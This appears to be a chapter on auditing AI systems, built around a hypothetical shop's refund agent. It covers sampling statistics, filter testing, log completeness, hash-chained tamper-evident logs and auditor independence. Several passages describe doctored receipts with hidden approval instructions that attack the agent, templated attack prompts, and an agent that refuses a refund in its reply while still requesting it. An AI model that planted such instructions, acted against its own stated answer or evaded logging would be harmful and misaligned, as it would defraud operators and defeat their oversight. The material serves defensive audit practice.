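A safety framework is a company's own set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. To test it, the auditor looks for documented cases in which it stopped or materially changed a decision to develop or release a model. One convincing case shows that the framework can override commercial pressure. If there are none, either the framework doesn't affect decisions or no model has come close to its limits. A company could also delay a minor release by a week just to create evidence for the auditor.

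The auditor can turn this search into a test of operation by starting with the evaluations. The population would be every release decision in the year for which an evaluation result had crossed one of the framework's limits. A release without the prescribed safeguards would be a deviation. If the population is empty, the framework never had to operate, and the auditor can conclude only on its design.

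Gomez and colleagues also suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. A company that keeps dissent out of its minutes would pass this test, so the auditor should also interview the people who were likely to object.

### Control tests and outcome tests

An outcome test checks for the harm itself, whereas the tests above examine a control or its records. Financial auditors call this a substantive procedure, which XRB defines as a procedure designed to detect material misstatements, meaning errors in the accounts large enough to matter. At the shop, the auditor could draw 100 paid refunds of any size and work out from the orders and the policy whether the shop owed them. The auditor could also attack the complete agent in a test environment and count the refunds it requests.

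Generative systems usually need both. Customers can phrase a request in many ways, and the shop chose its controls by guessing which phrasings matter. An outcome test can reveal harm from causes nobody had listed, but it covers only the requests that someone made and the model version that answered them. If the test finds no harm in a quarter, that may only mean that no skilled fraudster tried, and the $100 hold would still limit the loss when one does.

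Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, matches six categories of risk to kinds of test. The framework draws on earlier research and on experience with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. It would be fairly easy to adapt to the shop:

| Risk | Kind of test | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts | Ask how long customers have to return a lamp |
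| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system must refuse or redirect | Ask for medical advice about a product |
| Privacy and security | Planted fictitious personal data; hidden instructions | Try to extract an invented customer's address |
| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of prompts that differ in one personal attribute | Send the same complaint under different names |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each change | Rerun the engineers' test conversations |
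| Adversarial misuse | Open-ended attacks, then replays of those that worked | Repeat the lamp fraud after every fix |

Most of these are outcome tests when the auditor runs them on the whole system. Zhou also runs the harmful-advice prompts on the filters alone, which is a control test. At the shop, the auditor could send the 200 attacks to the filter and then to the complete agent, and should record a result for each. AS 1105 allows a procedure to serve more than one purpose if the auditor achieves each objective.

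The shop already runs a fixed set of tests as a control, and the auditor can rerun it to see whether the results hold.

Some of Zhou's automated checks would need changing for the refund agent. The checks for harmful advice search for typical refusal phrases, but the agent could refuse a refund in its reply and still request it from the payment system. The auditor should therefore check the agent's actions as well as its replies.

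Zhou wants companies to set thresholds and decision rules in advance, such as those for blocking a release, but the framework doesn't supply any, so the auditor still has to decide what counts as passing. The framework is a useful list of tests, but it hasn't been tried across several organisations.

Financial auditors may be allowed to skip outcome tests more often. ISA 330 requires these tests for every material class of transactions, whatever the risk rating, but the IAASB has proposed dropping this rule. According to the AUASB, control tests alone would be enough only if the risk before controls isn't near the top of the scale, the auditor hasn't classed it as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. They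 would apply to financial years starting about 18 months after approval, so probably from 2029.

These standards govern audits of financial statements, but the proposed conditions are a sensible guide for AI audits too. An access rule in ordinary code might meet them, but a filter against hidden instructions probably wouldn't, because attackers keep finding new ways to get past it.

### When the two tests disagree

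Suppose employees released all 60 sampled refunds on time, but seven of the 100 refunds in the outcome test weren't owed. The auditor has to find out why before concluding anything. All seven may have been below $100, which would mean the hold has a design gap, or employees may have approved them without reading them. In either case, the auditor could still sign the narrow claim that employees released large refunds before payment, but not the claim that the shop prevents wrongful refunds.

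A control can also work poorly even when few errors result. Suppose the filter blocks only 150 of the 200 attacks, but just one of the other 50 leads to a refund because the model ignores the rest. The single refund isn't grounds for calling the filter good enough, because the PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works from the absence of errors, and XRB has the same rule. Errors that auditors do find, however, count as evidence against the controls.

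The filter has therefore failed its test. The model's own resistance protected the shop, but that resistance may change with the vendor's next update. The shop can repair the filter, or add the model's resistance to the matrix as a control and test it after every update.

### Early testing of an assurance prototype

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype that grades both process and outcomes at each stage of a system's life, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They tried it on two real systems: a tool for tagging business documents at a large company, where they interviewed four people, and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven.

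The interviews uncovered several problems. The company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool with little evidence that it was feasible. Its developers hadn't properly consulted the future users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but couldn't get concrete information.

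Kim and colleagues then showed the prototype to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it sound. Three worried about errors, such as those that might arise from differences in assessors' skill or judgement. One called it too high-level, and another couldn't imagine any of their former employers submitting to third-party assurance.

The two trials are decent evidence that structured interviews can find faults in a process. They provide almost no evidence about the outcome grades, because the researchers didn't collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system. The researchers also ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear whether an outside auditor would have given the same grades.

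### Making "appropriate oversight" testable

Assessors are especially likely to disagree about a criterion such as "appropriate oversight". ISAE 3000 requires criteria that let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results, and the word "appropriate" can't do that alone.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend breaking a legal principle down into tasks, documents and checks that someone can audit. For human oversight, they want operators to be able to inspect the key variables behind a decision, override the system and record what they decided. If the shop claims that its employees exercise appropriate oversight of large refunds, the auditor might agree on four criteria with it:

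- The approval screen shows the order, the conversation and the relevant part of the refund policy.
- An employee can refuse a refund, and the refusal stops the payment.
- Employees have at least two minutes for each case.
- Employees refuse at least 18 of 20 unjustified refunds that the auditor plants in the queue, with payment switched off.

The first two checks are mainly about design. An employee could have a good screen and plenty of time and still approve everything, so the planted refunds are the most informative check.

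Another method is to describe several levels of quality, as Kim and colleagues do. This works well at the bottom of their scale, where an assessor can establish whether a team has considered how people do the task today. Grades near the top are harder to tell apart. For one item, the second, third and highest grades for outcomes depend partly on whether the system aligns with "some", "most" or simply "existing" best practices. Two assessors should grade the same system separately before anyone relies on such distinctions.

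Both methods have drawbacks. An employee who notices a new kind of fraud and warns colleagues is exercising good oversight, but this meets none of the four criteria. The shop can also meet the criteria without improving oversight once it knows what they are, by training employees to spot planted refunds or making the screen stay open for two minutes.

Who chooses the criteria also matters. The shop has an incentive to pick ones it can pass, while an auditor who writes them is partly auditing their own idea of good oversight. The report should therefore state who proposed each criterion and why the auditor accepted it. It should conclude only that oversight met these four criteria, not that it was appropriate. To catch some of what the criteria miss, the auditor could ask an experienced payments specialist to read ten cases without a checklist and give a reasoned opinion on each.

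## How many cases to test

The shop's auditor draws 60 of the 2,400 large refunds and tolerates a deviation rate of 5%. A lower tolerable rate requires a larger sample. The auditor would need about 300 refunds to rule out a rate of 1%.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

If 5% of the large refunds went out without proper approval, a refund drawn at random would have a 0.95 probability of being properly approved, and the probability that n refunds in a row were all properly approved would be 0.95 to the power n. For 59 refunds, this is 0.0485. So if the true rate were 5% or more, an auditor who drew 59 refunds would find all of them properly approved less than once in 20 attempts. Statisticians say that such a sample puts the rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

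For any other rate p, the auditor needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05:

| Deviation rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate. A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many cases.

The size of the population has little effect on how many cases to test. Because the shop has only 2,400 large refunds, it could test 58 instead of 59. *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, describes the effect as generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population.

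The calculation behind a 95% confidence level assumes a deviation rate and gives the chance of a clean sample at that rate. The chance that the true rate is below 5% also depends on how likely a higher rate was before the test. After a clean sample, an auditor should therefore still be more worried about a shop with a history of lost approvals than about one without. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, the UK Financial Reporting Council's comparison of seven audit firms, instead explains a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the tested balance is not materially misstated.

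### When the sample contains a deviation

If one of the 59 refunds lacks approval, the observed rate is only 1.7%, but the auditor can no longer rule out a true rate of 5%. The calculation must also include the chance of drawing exactly one deviation, so the auditor solves (1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05 for p and gets an upper limit of about 8%. To rule out 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 93 if allowing for one deviation, or 124 if allowing for two.

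PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, includes an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The auditor may accept the control if 60 cases show no deviations and may reject it if they show two or more. The example doesn't cover a single deviation. By the formula, one deviation in 60 cases gives an upper limit of 7.7%, so the control fails because this is above the tolerable 5%.

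The auditor must choose between testing 59 refunds and testing 93 before starting. If auditors could draw another 34 refunds after finding one deviation in the first 59, and pass the control if those 34 were clean, a bad control would be more likely to pass. At a true deviation rate of exactly 5%, it would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. For this reason, GAO tells auditors not to apply its tables to a sample they have extended afterwards.

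Some firms are less strict. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six large international firms. Two said that an auditor who finds a deviation may double the sample and accept the control if the auditor finds no more. With an initial sample of 59, this raises the risk of passing a control with a 5% deviation rate only slightly, to 5.6%. Another expert said that their firm typically doesn't extend samples because it would probably find more deviations.

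The cause of deviations can matter more than their number. In GAO's example, a control lapsed for one month because of staff turnover, and the auditor may still rely on it for the rest of the year. If all the shop's deviations come from a trainee in August, the auditor could conclude separately on July and September, as long as enough of the tested refunds fall in those months.

### What customary sample sizes support

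Many auditors take the sample size from a table based on how often the control runs. GAO's manual includes such a table, based on an AICPA guide, for controls that run weekly or less often. For controls that run more often, including daily ones, the manual lists sample sizes of 45 cases with no deviations or 78 with one.

| How often the control runs | Cases to test | Deviations that a clean result can't rule out at 95% confidence |
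|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 to 4 | 8 of 12 if the auditor tests 2; 5 of 12 if the auditor tests 4 |
| Weekly | 5 to 9 | 22 of 52 if the auditor tests 5; 13 of 52 if the auditor tests 9 |
| Daily or more often | 45 | About 6% of all cases |

The last column assumes a random draw. The figures for weekly and monthly controls are less alarming than they look, because GAO doesn't expect these small selections to support a conclusion alone. The auditor combines them with walkthroughs, knowledge of the staff and experience from earlier years. An auditor on a first visit to a company with a new AI agent has less of this other evidence and should test more.

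The 45 cases rule out a rate of 5% at 90% confidence. GAO generally accepts 90% for controls because other procedures add to the evidence. When auditors test directly whether transactions complied with a law and the related controls are weak, GAO raises the level to 95% and the minimum sample to 58. For a large population, 58 cases fall just short of 95% confidence, probably because of rounding.

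Audit firms' sample sizes vary more than GAO's table suggests. The FRC found that firms tested 10 to 60 items for controls that operate several times a day, although they rarely used the extremes. Christensen and colleagues used firms' answers to calculate sample sizes of 22 to 59. A firm that tests 22 items tolerates a deviation rate of 10% and accepts 90% confidence.

Two of the seven firms in the FRC's review let their auditors plan for one deviation by raising the sample from 25 to 40. If an auditor finds no deviations in a sample of 25, or one in a sample of 40, the auditor can be 95% confident that the deviation rate is below about 11%. At the shop, 11% would be about 270 large refunds, more than twice the 120 that the auditor tolerates.

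A smaller sample can still be defensible. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less if the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if other tests of the control contribute evidence. But the auditor has to explain what that other evidence is. When the FRC inspected audit files, it found that teams usually gave no explanation for relying on other procedures, and some had tested too few items to reach a conclusion.

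### Random samples and the auditor's judgement

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, calls a sample statistical only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Any other sample is nonstatistical. The PCAOB accepts both kinds but expects a nonstatistical sample to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger. An auditor therefore can't justify testing 15 refunds instead of 59 by calling the sample a matter of judgement.

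In haphazard selection, a common nonstatistical method, the auditor scrolls through a list and picks items without any system. The auditor tries to avoid bias but may still skip the refunds with long, confusing conversations. The confidence figures don't apply to such a sample, because nobody knows how likely each refund was to be picked. The FRC found several audits where the files recorded a random selection although the team had picked the items haphazardly.

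Haphazard selection made sense when records were on paper, but the shop can export its refunds as a file, so the auditor can make a random draw in a few minutes. If the auditor keeps the file and the random generator's starting number, a colleague can repeat the draw and get the same 60 refunds.

### Why one test is not enough for a model

Auditors often test a conventional automated control only once. The payment system makes the same comparison for every refund, so if it holds a $101 refund today, it would also have held one yesterday, unless someone changed the program or its settings. Sampling more refunds would add little, and Christensen and colleagues found that firms use sampling less often for automated controls than for manual ones.

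Testing once means testing each path through the program once. A test in dollars won't show how the program handles a refund in pounds. The auditor also needs evidence that the program stayed the same, and GAO has auditors test the controls that protect it, such as limits on who can change the code.

These arguments fail for an input filter that is itself a language model. Such a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might block a particular doctored receipt nine times out of ten. The filter would then probably pass a single test with that receipt, but a customer who uploaded it seven times would have a better than even chance of getting it through. To show that the receipt gets through less than 5% of the time, the auditor would have to send it 59 times without a failure.

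Engineers can make a model's output more stable by lowering its temperature, a setting for how much randomness it uses, or by fixing the random generator's starting number. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls both methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model. They also don't make the filter better, since it may let the same receipt through every time.

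### What repeated runs can add

Fifty-nine runs of one receipt are no evidence about any other receipt. Wang separates the two sources of uncertainty with a standard formula:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs of the same question

More runs reduce only the second part. Suppose the auditor sends 100 different attack prompts to the filter ten times each, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts get through. If each prompt has a one-in-ten chance on every run, the 1,000 results are as good as 1,000 independent cases, and the success rate is 10% with a margin of about 1.9 percentage points. If instead the same ten prompts get through every time and the other 90 never do, the repeats add no information, and the margin is about 5.9 points. An auditor who treats all 1,000 results as independent will report 1.9 points in both situations.

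Errors of this size occur in practice. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those evaluators typically report. A standard error measures how much a result would vary from sample to sample. That comparison comes from earlier work. *evalci* also reanalyses a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

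Repeated runs can add little precision to the estimate of a single score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this on a benchmark of 99 coding problems. Any number of repeats could shrink the margin of error by at most 23%, and by at most 14% for the median model. Treating all runs as independent overstated or understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two. The paper recommends running each problem two or three times to see how much the answers vary. It then calculates the margin of error by resampling whole problems, keeping each problem's runs together. The paper leaves open whether the 23% limit also applies at higher temperatures.

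Averaging over repeated runs can help a great deal, however, when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions, as Wang does. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other too, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and most of what remains is typically variation between runs. In one of Wang's examples, a model answers about half of the 164 coding questions in HumanEval correctly. Two models' overall scores must then differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. If the evaluator compares the models question by question and averages over several runs, a difference of two to four points is enough.

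Whether to use more prompts or repeat the same ones therefore depends on the auditor's question. To estimate how many attacks the filter catches, the auditor needs many different prompts. To find out whether September's version of the filter is worse than July's, the auditor needs to run the same prompts through both versions, several times each.

### Similar prompts count for less

Attack prompts also tend to resemble one another. A tester writes a few templates, such as a receipt with a hidden approval from a manager, and a program then varies the names, amounts and wording. A filter that recognises the template will probably block most of its variants, so the 30th variant is much less informative than the first.

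Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each template has m variants and results within a template have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

For 300 attack prompts built from 10 templates, with 30 variants each and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 prompts are therefore equivalent to about 300 / 6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones. If a filter blocks all 300, an auditor who ignores the templates will conclude that fewer than 1% of such attacks get through, but the results support only an upper limit of about 7%.

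Writing more variants of the same templates barely helps. With 3,000 prompts from the same 10 templates, the equivalent number of independent prompts rises from 44 to 49, and it can never exceed 50. With 100 templates and three variants of each, 300 prompts are equivalent to 214 independent ones. The auditor should therefore put the effort into new templates, even though they take more work to write than new variants.

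The correlation is hard to establish. The auditor can estimate it when some attacks succeed, by measuring how strongly the successes cluster in certain templates. But if the filter blocks every attack, there is no variation to estimate it from, so the auditor has to assume a value, preferably based on earlier tests of similar filters, and write it down.

The usual margins of error are also unreliable in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise margins based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. The standard error for a share θ of N cases is √(θ(1 − θ)/N), which is zero when no attack succeeds. An evaluator who tries 30 attacks without success would therefore report a success rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, although by the rule for clean samples the true rate could be almost 10%.

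Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which also works in small samples, or a Bayesian method. They consider exact intervals wider than necessary. The rule for clean samples uses the same arithmetic as exact intervals, but an auditor can tolerate the extra width because it errs on the side of caution. A common correction for grouped questions also failed in their simulations when there was little data, so the figure of 44 is only a rough guide.

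The shop's filter test allows ten misses in 200 attacks, but the attacks are variants of only ten patterns. If the attacks were independent, a filter that missed ten could still have a true miss rate of about 8%, and its failures could cost about $2,800 a quarter. Adding the $2,160 that the auditor expects from unapproved large refunds brings the total to about $4,960, just within the board's limit of $5,000. But if results for variants of the same pattern have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 attacks provide only as much information as 42 independent ones. The true miss rate could then be about 15%, and the filter's failures alone could cost $5,200. The auditor should add patterns or allow fewer misses.

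### When to test everything

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the time and cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. For many digital records, examining everything now takes very little time or money. The shop's auditor can compare the release and payment times of all 2,400 large refunds with a single database query. The auditor can then use the sample of 60 for reperformance, which a person has to do.

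Sampling is also a poor way to show that something never happened. To be 95% confident that not one of the 2,400 refunds lacked approval, the auditor would have to test 2,280 of them. The auditor tolerates no failures of the order lookup, so it makes sense to compare the logged-in customer with the order's owner for every request in the log.

When a population is small, testing every case takes little work. The shop held only 13 weekly reviews in the quarter, so the auditor can read the notes from all of them. If a frontier developer made eight release decisions in a year, the auditor should examine all eight. GAO mentions testing every instance of a control that operates only once or twice a year.

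Testing every case removes only sampling error. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor failed to recognise the error. The query of release times also misses any refund that isn't on the list. An auditor can test the filter on every past message, but not on every message a customer might send next month.

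### When to look for trouble

An auditor who wants to find failures shouldn't rely on a random sample. If three of the 2,400 refunds were fraudulent, a random sample of 60 would miss all three about 93% of the time. The auditor could instead pick refunds just above $100, refunds issued at night, or refunds released by an employee who approved 300 in an hour.

Auditors should record the reasons for their choice in the audit file. The FRC praised one team that selected items by risk and documented why. Other teams tested everything above a certain amount without explaining why that amount mattered.

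A targeted sample can't support an estimate of the overall rate. Suppose a trainee released 100 of the quarter's 2,400 large refunds, 20 of them without authority, and the other 2,300 were in order. An auditor who tests only the trainee's refunds will find a deviation rate of 20%, although the rate for the quarter is 0.8%. A targeted sample can also understate the rate. An auditor who suspects night-time refunds and tests only those may find nothing wrong and miss the trainee's 20. Red-team exercises have the same limitation when a skilled adversary selects the attacks, because the success rate depends on which attacks are selected.

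The auditor can combine both methods by testing all the risky cases and a random sample of the rest. All seven firms in the FRC's review allow this. At the shop, the auditor would find the trainee's 20 deviations, and might then test 59 of the other 2,300 refunds and find no deviations. Those 2,300 refunds could still contain up to 115 deviations. That would bring the total to 135, or 5.6% of all 2,400 refunds, which is more than the auditor tolerates. If the auditor tested 68 refunds and found no deviations, the maximum total would be just below the limit of 120.

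## Evidence from tools, settings and logs

All these calculations assume the auditor has a complete list of refunds with correct release times. The list comes from the shop's own systems, as does most other evidence about an AI agent. Before relying on such evidence, the auditor has to know what it can prove, who produced it, whether it is complete and accurate, whether anyone could have altered it, and whether it concerns the version of the agent that customers used.

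### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove at the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration export | The limit on the hold was $100 at the time of the export | The limit in August; whether the hold stopped any payment |
| Access list | Who could release refunds or change the limit on that date | Who did so; whether two people shared a login |
| Change history | When the prompt, filter or limit changed, and under whose login | Changes that bypassed the system keeping the history |
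| Monitoring alert | The monitor noticed something at a certain time | Whether anyone acted; what the monitor missed |
| Record of prompts and tool calls | What the agent received and which refunds it requested | Whether money moved; anything the agent did without logging it |
| Dashboard | What managers saw | How the software calculated the figure and what it left out |

Auditors can tell from an agent's configuration what it could do, but they need a record of its work to tell what it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's settings include an approval step, but they also let it email any address, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. An export of these settings is enough to prove that the permissions are too broad, but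 it doesn't show whether anyone approved the emails sent in March.

The same is true of the shop's input filter. The settings page may show that the filter is on and in blocking mode, but an engineer could have rerouted customers' messages around it in August. The auditor therefore also needs the filter's log, which records what it blocked. If the filter blocked 304 attempts in the quarter, or about 23 a week, two weeks in August with no blocks need an explanation. The auditor can also type a known attack into the customer chat and check that the filter blocks and logs it.

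### Who wrote the record

In Zhao's example, the agent sends an attachment to a press address after a user confirms the email in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, and the mail gateway's log contains the delivery. But the firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to approve the recipient and the attachment by name before the email is sent. The server's log contains no such approval, so the claim about every email is false. Without that log, the auditor would have had only the agent's own record that it had permission.

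The refund agent might likewise log "approved by manager" because it read those words on a doctored receipt. The auditor should instead use the payment system's release record, which the agent can't write. The auditor should also check that the release matches the refund's order, amount and recipient, since an employee might have approved $120 to the customer's original card when the agent sent $1,200 to a gift card.

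Zhao treats a claim as undecidable if a necessary record is lost, for instance when a storage migration destroys an hour of the server's log. The shop's test counts a missing release record as a deviation. The difference is reasonable because Zhao wants to know whether a claim is true, while the test checks whether the auditor can rely on a control. The auditor should still list lost records separately from payments that nobody approved, because the two problems need different fixes.

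### Matching records in both directions

The auditor checks that the agent's log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. For refunds, that record is the payment ledger, which the auditor first checks against bank statements from every payment provider.

Suppose the ledger contains the 2,400 refunds above $100. The agent's log contains 2,663 requests above $100, of which employees refused 267. That leaves 2,396 requests that should have led to a payment. The totals differ by only four, which looks like a minor discrepancy. But when the auditor matches individual entries by order number, amount and recipient, only 2,391 agree:

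- Nine payments have no logged request. An employee may have issued them by hand, or the agent may have a route to the payment system that nobody logs.
- Five approved requests have no payment. The bank may have rejected them, they may have been pending on 30 September, or the log may contain duplicates.

Checking ledger payments against the agent's log reveals missing log entries, and the reverse check reveals log entries for payments that never happened. The nine payments are also a reason to draw the sample of 60 from the ledger, because a sample drawn from the log could never include them.

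The ledger doesn't record order lookups because they move no money, so the auditor compares the agent's log with the order system's own access log. Even if the two logs match, an action could have bypassed both.

An export can also be incomplete because the tool that made it stopped early. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that takes digital fingerprints of public web addresses. The company excluded 82 of 3,413 addresses because its tool might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the tool had read.

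Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. Without this information, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the part observed. At the shop, an export that stops after 2,000 rows without warning would otherwise look like a full list of refunds.

### Whether the figures are right

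A test can still give the wrong result when the export is complete. Suppose the payment log uses universal time and the release records use New York time, which is four hours behind in summer. The shop pays a refund at 17:00 universal time, and an employee releases it at 14:00 New York time, which is 18:00 universal time. The auditor's query compares 14:00 with 17:00 and passes the refund, even though the shop paid it an hour before its release. The mistake affects every row, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal it.

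The auditor can catch such errors by tracing a few refunds back to the original screens. To check a dashboard figure, the auditor recalculates it from the underlying records. A display of "99% of messages scanned" may leave out the messages that matter most, those on which the filter timed out.

### Matching the tested version to the deployed one

The auditor also has to establish that customers used the tested version. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

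Suppose the shop runs its filter model on four of its own servers. The auditor compares the hash of the model file used in the 200 test attacks with the hash of the file loaded on each server. If one server's hash differs, the test doesn't cover messages that went through that server. The engineers may only have compressed the model to make it faster, but the hash doesn't show how much its behaviour changed, so the auditor should test the compressed version too.

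A hash that matches in October is not evidence that it matched in August. To check August, the auditor needs a log in which each server recorded the hash whenever it started. The auditor then compares this log with the change history.

The agent's main model is harder to check because it runs on the vendor's computers and the shop never sees the model file. The shop can record the model identifier returned with each answer, and hash its own prompt and tool definitions. The vendor might still change the model without changing the identifier. Rerunning the engineers' fixed test conversations could reveal this, though a small change might go unnoticed.

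Zhao would match the model, the tool definitions and every control, such as the approval step. The same model behaves quite differently if someone has removed its filter. Version numbers aren't always enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules that had the correct name and version but ran with most of its rules not loaded. The auditor should therefore check which rules are in force while the system is running.

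### How a tamper-evident log works

An ordinary log is a file or database table that an administrator can edit. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the edit visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes a common design called a hash chain. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The recorder numbers the first refund request and stores it with a fixed starting value.
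2. It calculates a hash from the starting value, the number and the content of the request, and stores this hash in the same row.
3. The second row contains the first row's hash, which goes into the calculation of the second row's own hash. Every later row continues the chain.
4. Someone changes an old refund from $950 to $95. The content of that row no longer produces the stored hash.
5. The person replaces the hash as well. The next row still contains the old one, so the person has to recalculate every later row.
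6. The auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning and finds the first row that doesn't fit.

An administrator with full control of the database can complete step 5 and produce a new, unbroken chain. To expose this, the shop has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone outside its control. The auditor gets the hash for 31 August directly from that party and checks whether it is still in the log. The administrator can then rewrite only the rows added since the last deposit without detection, so a daily deposit limits the exposure to one day's rows. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log. A trusted timestamping service is one alternative.

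Recalculating the whole chain means reading every row, so larger systems use a Merkle tree. A program hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left. To prove that one of 2,400 refunds is in the tree, the shop supplies only about 12 hashes and no other customer's data. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Public logs of this kind already hold the website certificates that browsers rely on.

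Operators can keep tamper-evident logs and still meet a duty to delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a digest of each conversation and the decision made, so the operator can erase the conversation and still verify the hash chain. But nobody can then read what the customer wrote, so the operator should keep the conversations until the audit is over. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in their sample audit finding, in which a company's normal deletion schedule had removed key data before anyone investigated an incident.

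None of this helps detect an event the recorder never received. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The nine refunds without a logged request would leave no break in the chain, and the auditor would find them only by starting from the ledger.

### What Article 12 requires and omits

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the systems must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the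 people who verified the result.

For all other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify what the logs must contain. As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. It also doesn't require a comparison with an independent record, or specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore comply even if its own administrators can rewrite the logs, and an auditor would still have to do all the checks described above.

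Article 12 doesn't apply yet. Older papers may give 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device

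Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III does not list answering customers or issuing refunds, so the shop would probably never have to comply.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes treat independence as a matter of people and money, and as something an auditor either has or doesn't. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that these codes miss two ways an audit of an AI agent can depend on the company being audited. The auditor may use an AI tool with the same blind spots as the agent, and the evidence may come from logs that the company can change. Their protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, safety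 filters and hosting.

| Grade | Who audits | On what substrate | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model and version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Ordinary logs under the provider's control |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses |
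| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware that proves which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of events, the audit gets grade 0. If the shop hires an outside firm that uses a newer version of the agent's model, shares some of its tools and reads the shop's ordinary logs, the grades are 2, 1 and 1, so the overall grade is 1. Stating only that the firm is independent would leave out the two lower grades.

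The protocol also caps the substrate grade at 1 if either side won't disclose which model and components it uses. A named person must sign the opinion, and an AI system may not.

The protocol grades some good evidence too low. Under its decision rule, a bank statement that the auditor gets directly from the bank would earn at most a 1 because it isn't in a signed, witnessed log, even though the shop can't alter it.

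Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different audits would detect four kinds of fault. An internal team with a same-family AI reviewer and ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in the other two. These percentages are based on assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, rather than measurements of real audits. Other plausible values change the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation also shows that the overall grade can mislead. An internal team with good technology and evidence (1, 3, 3) does better in the worst case than an outside firm with 2 on every scale, but has a lower overall grade. Readers therefore need all three grades, which the protocol requires auditors to publish.

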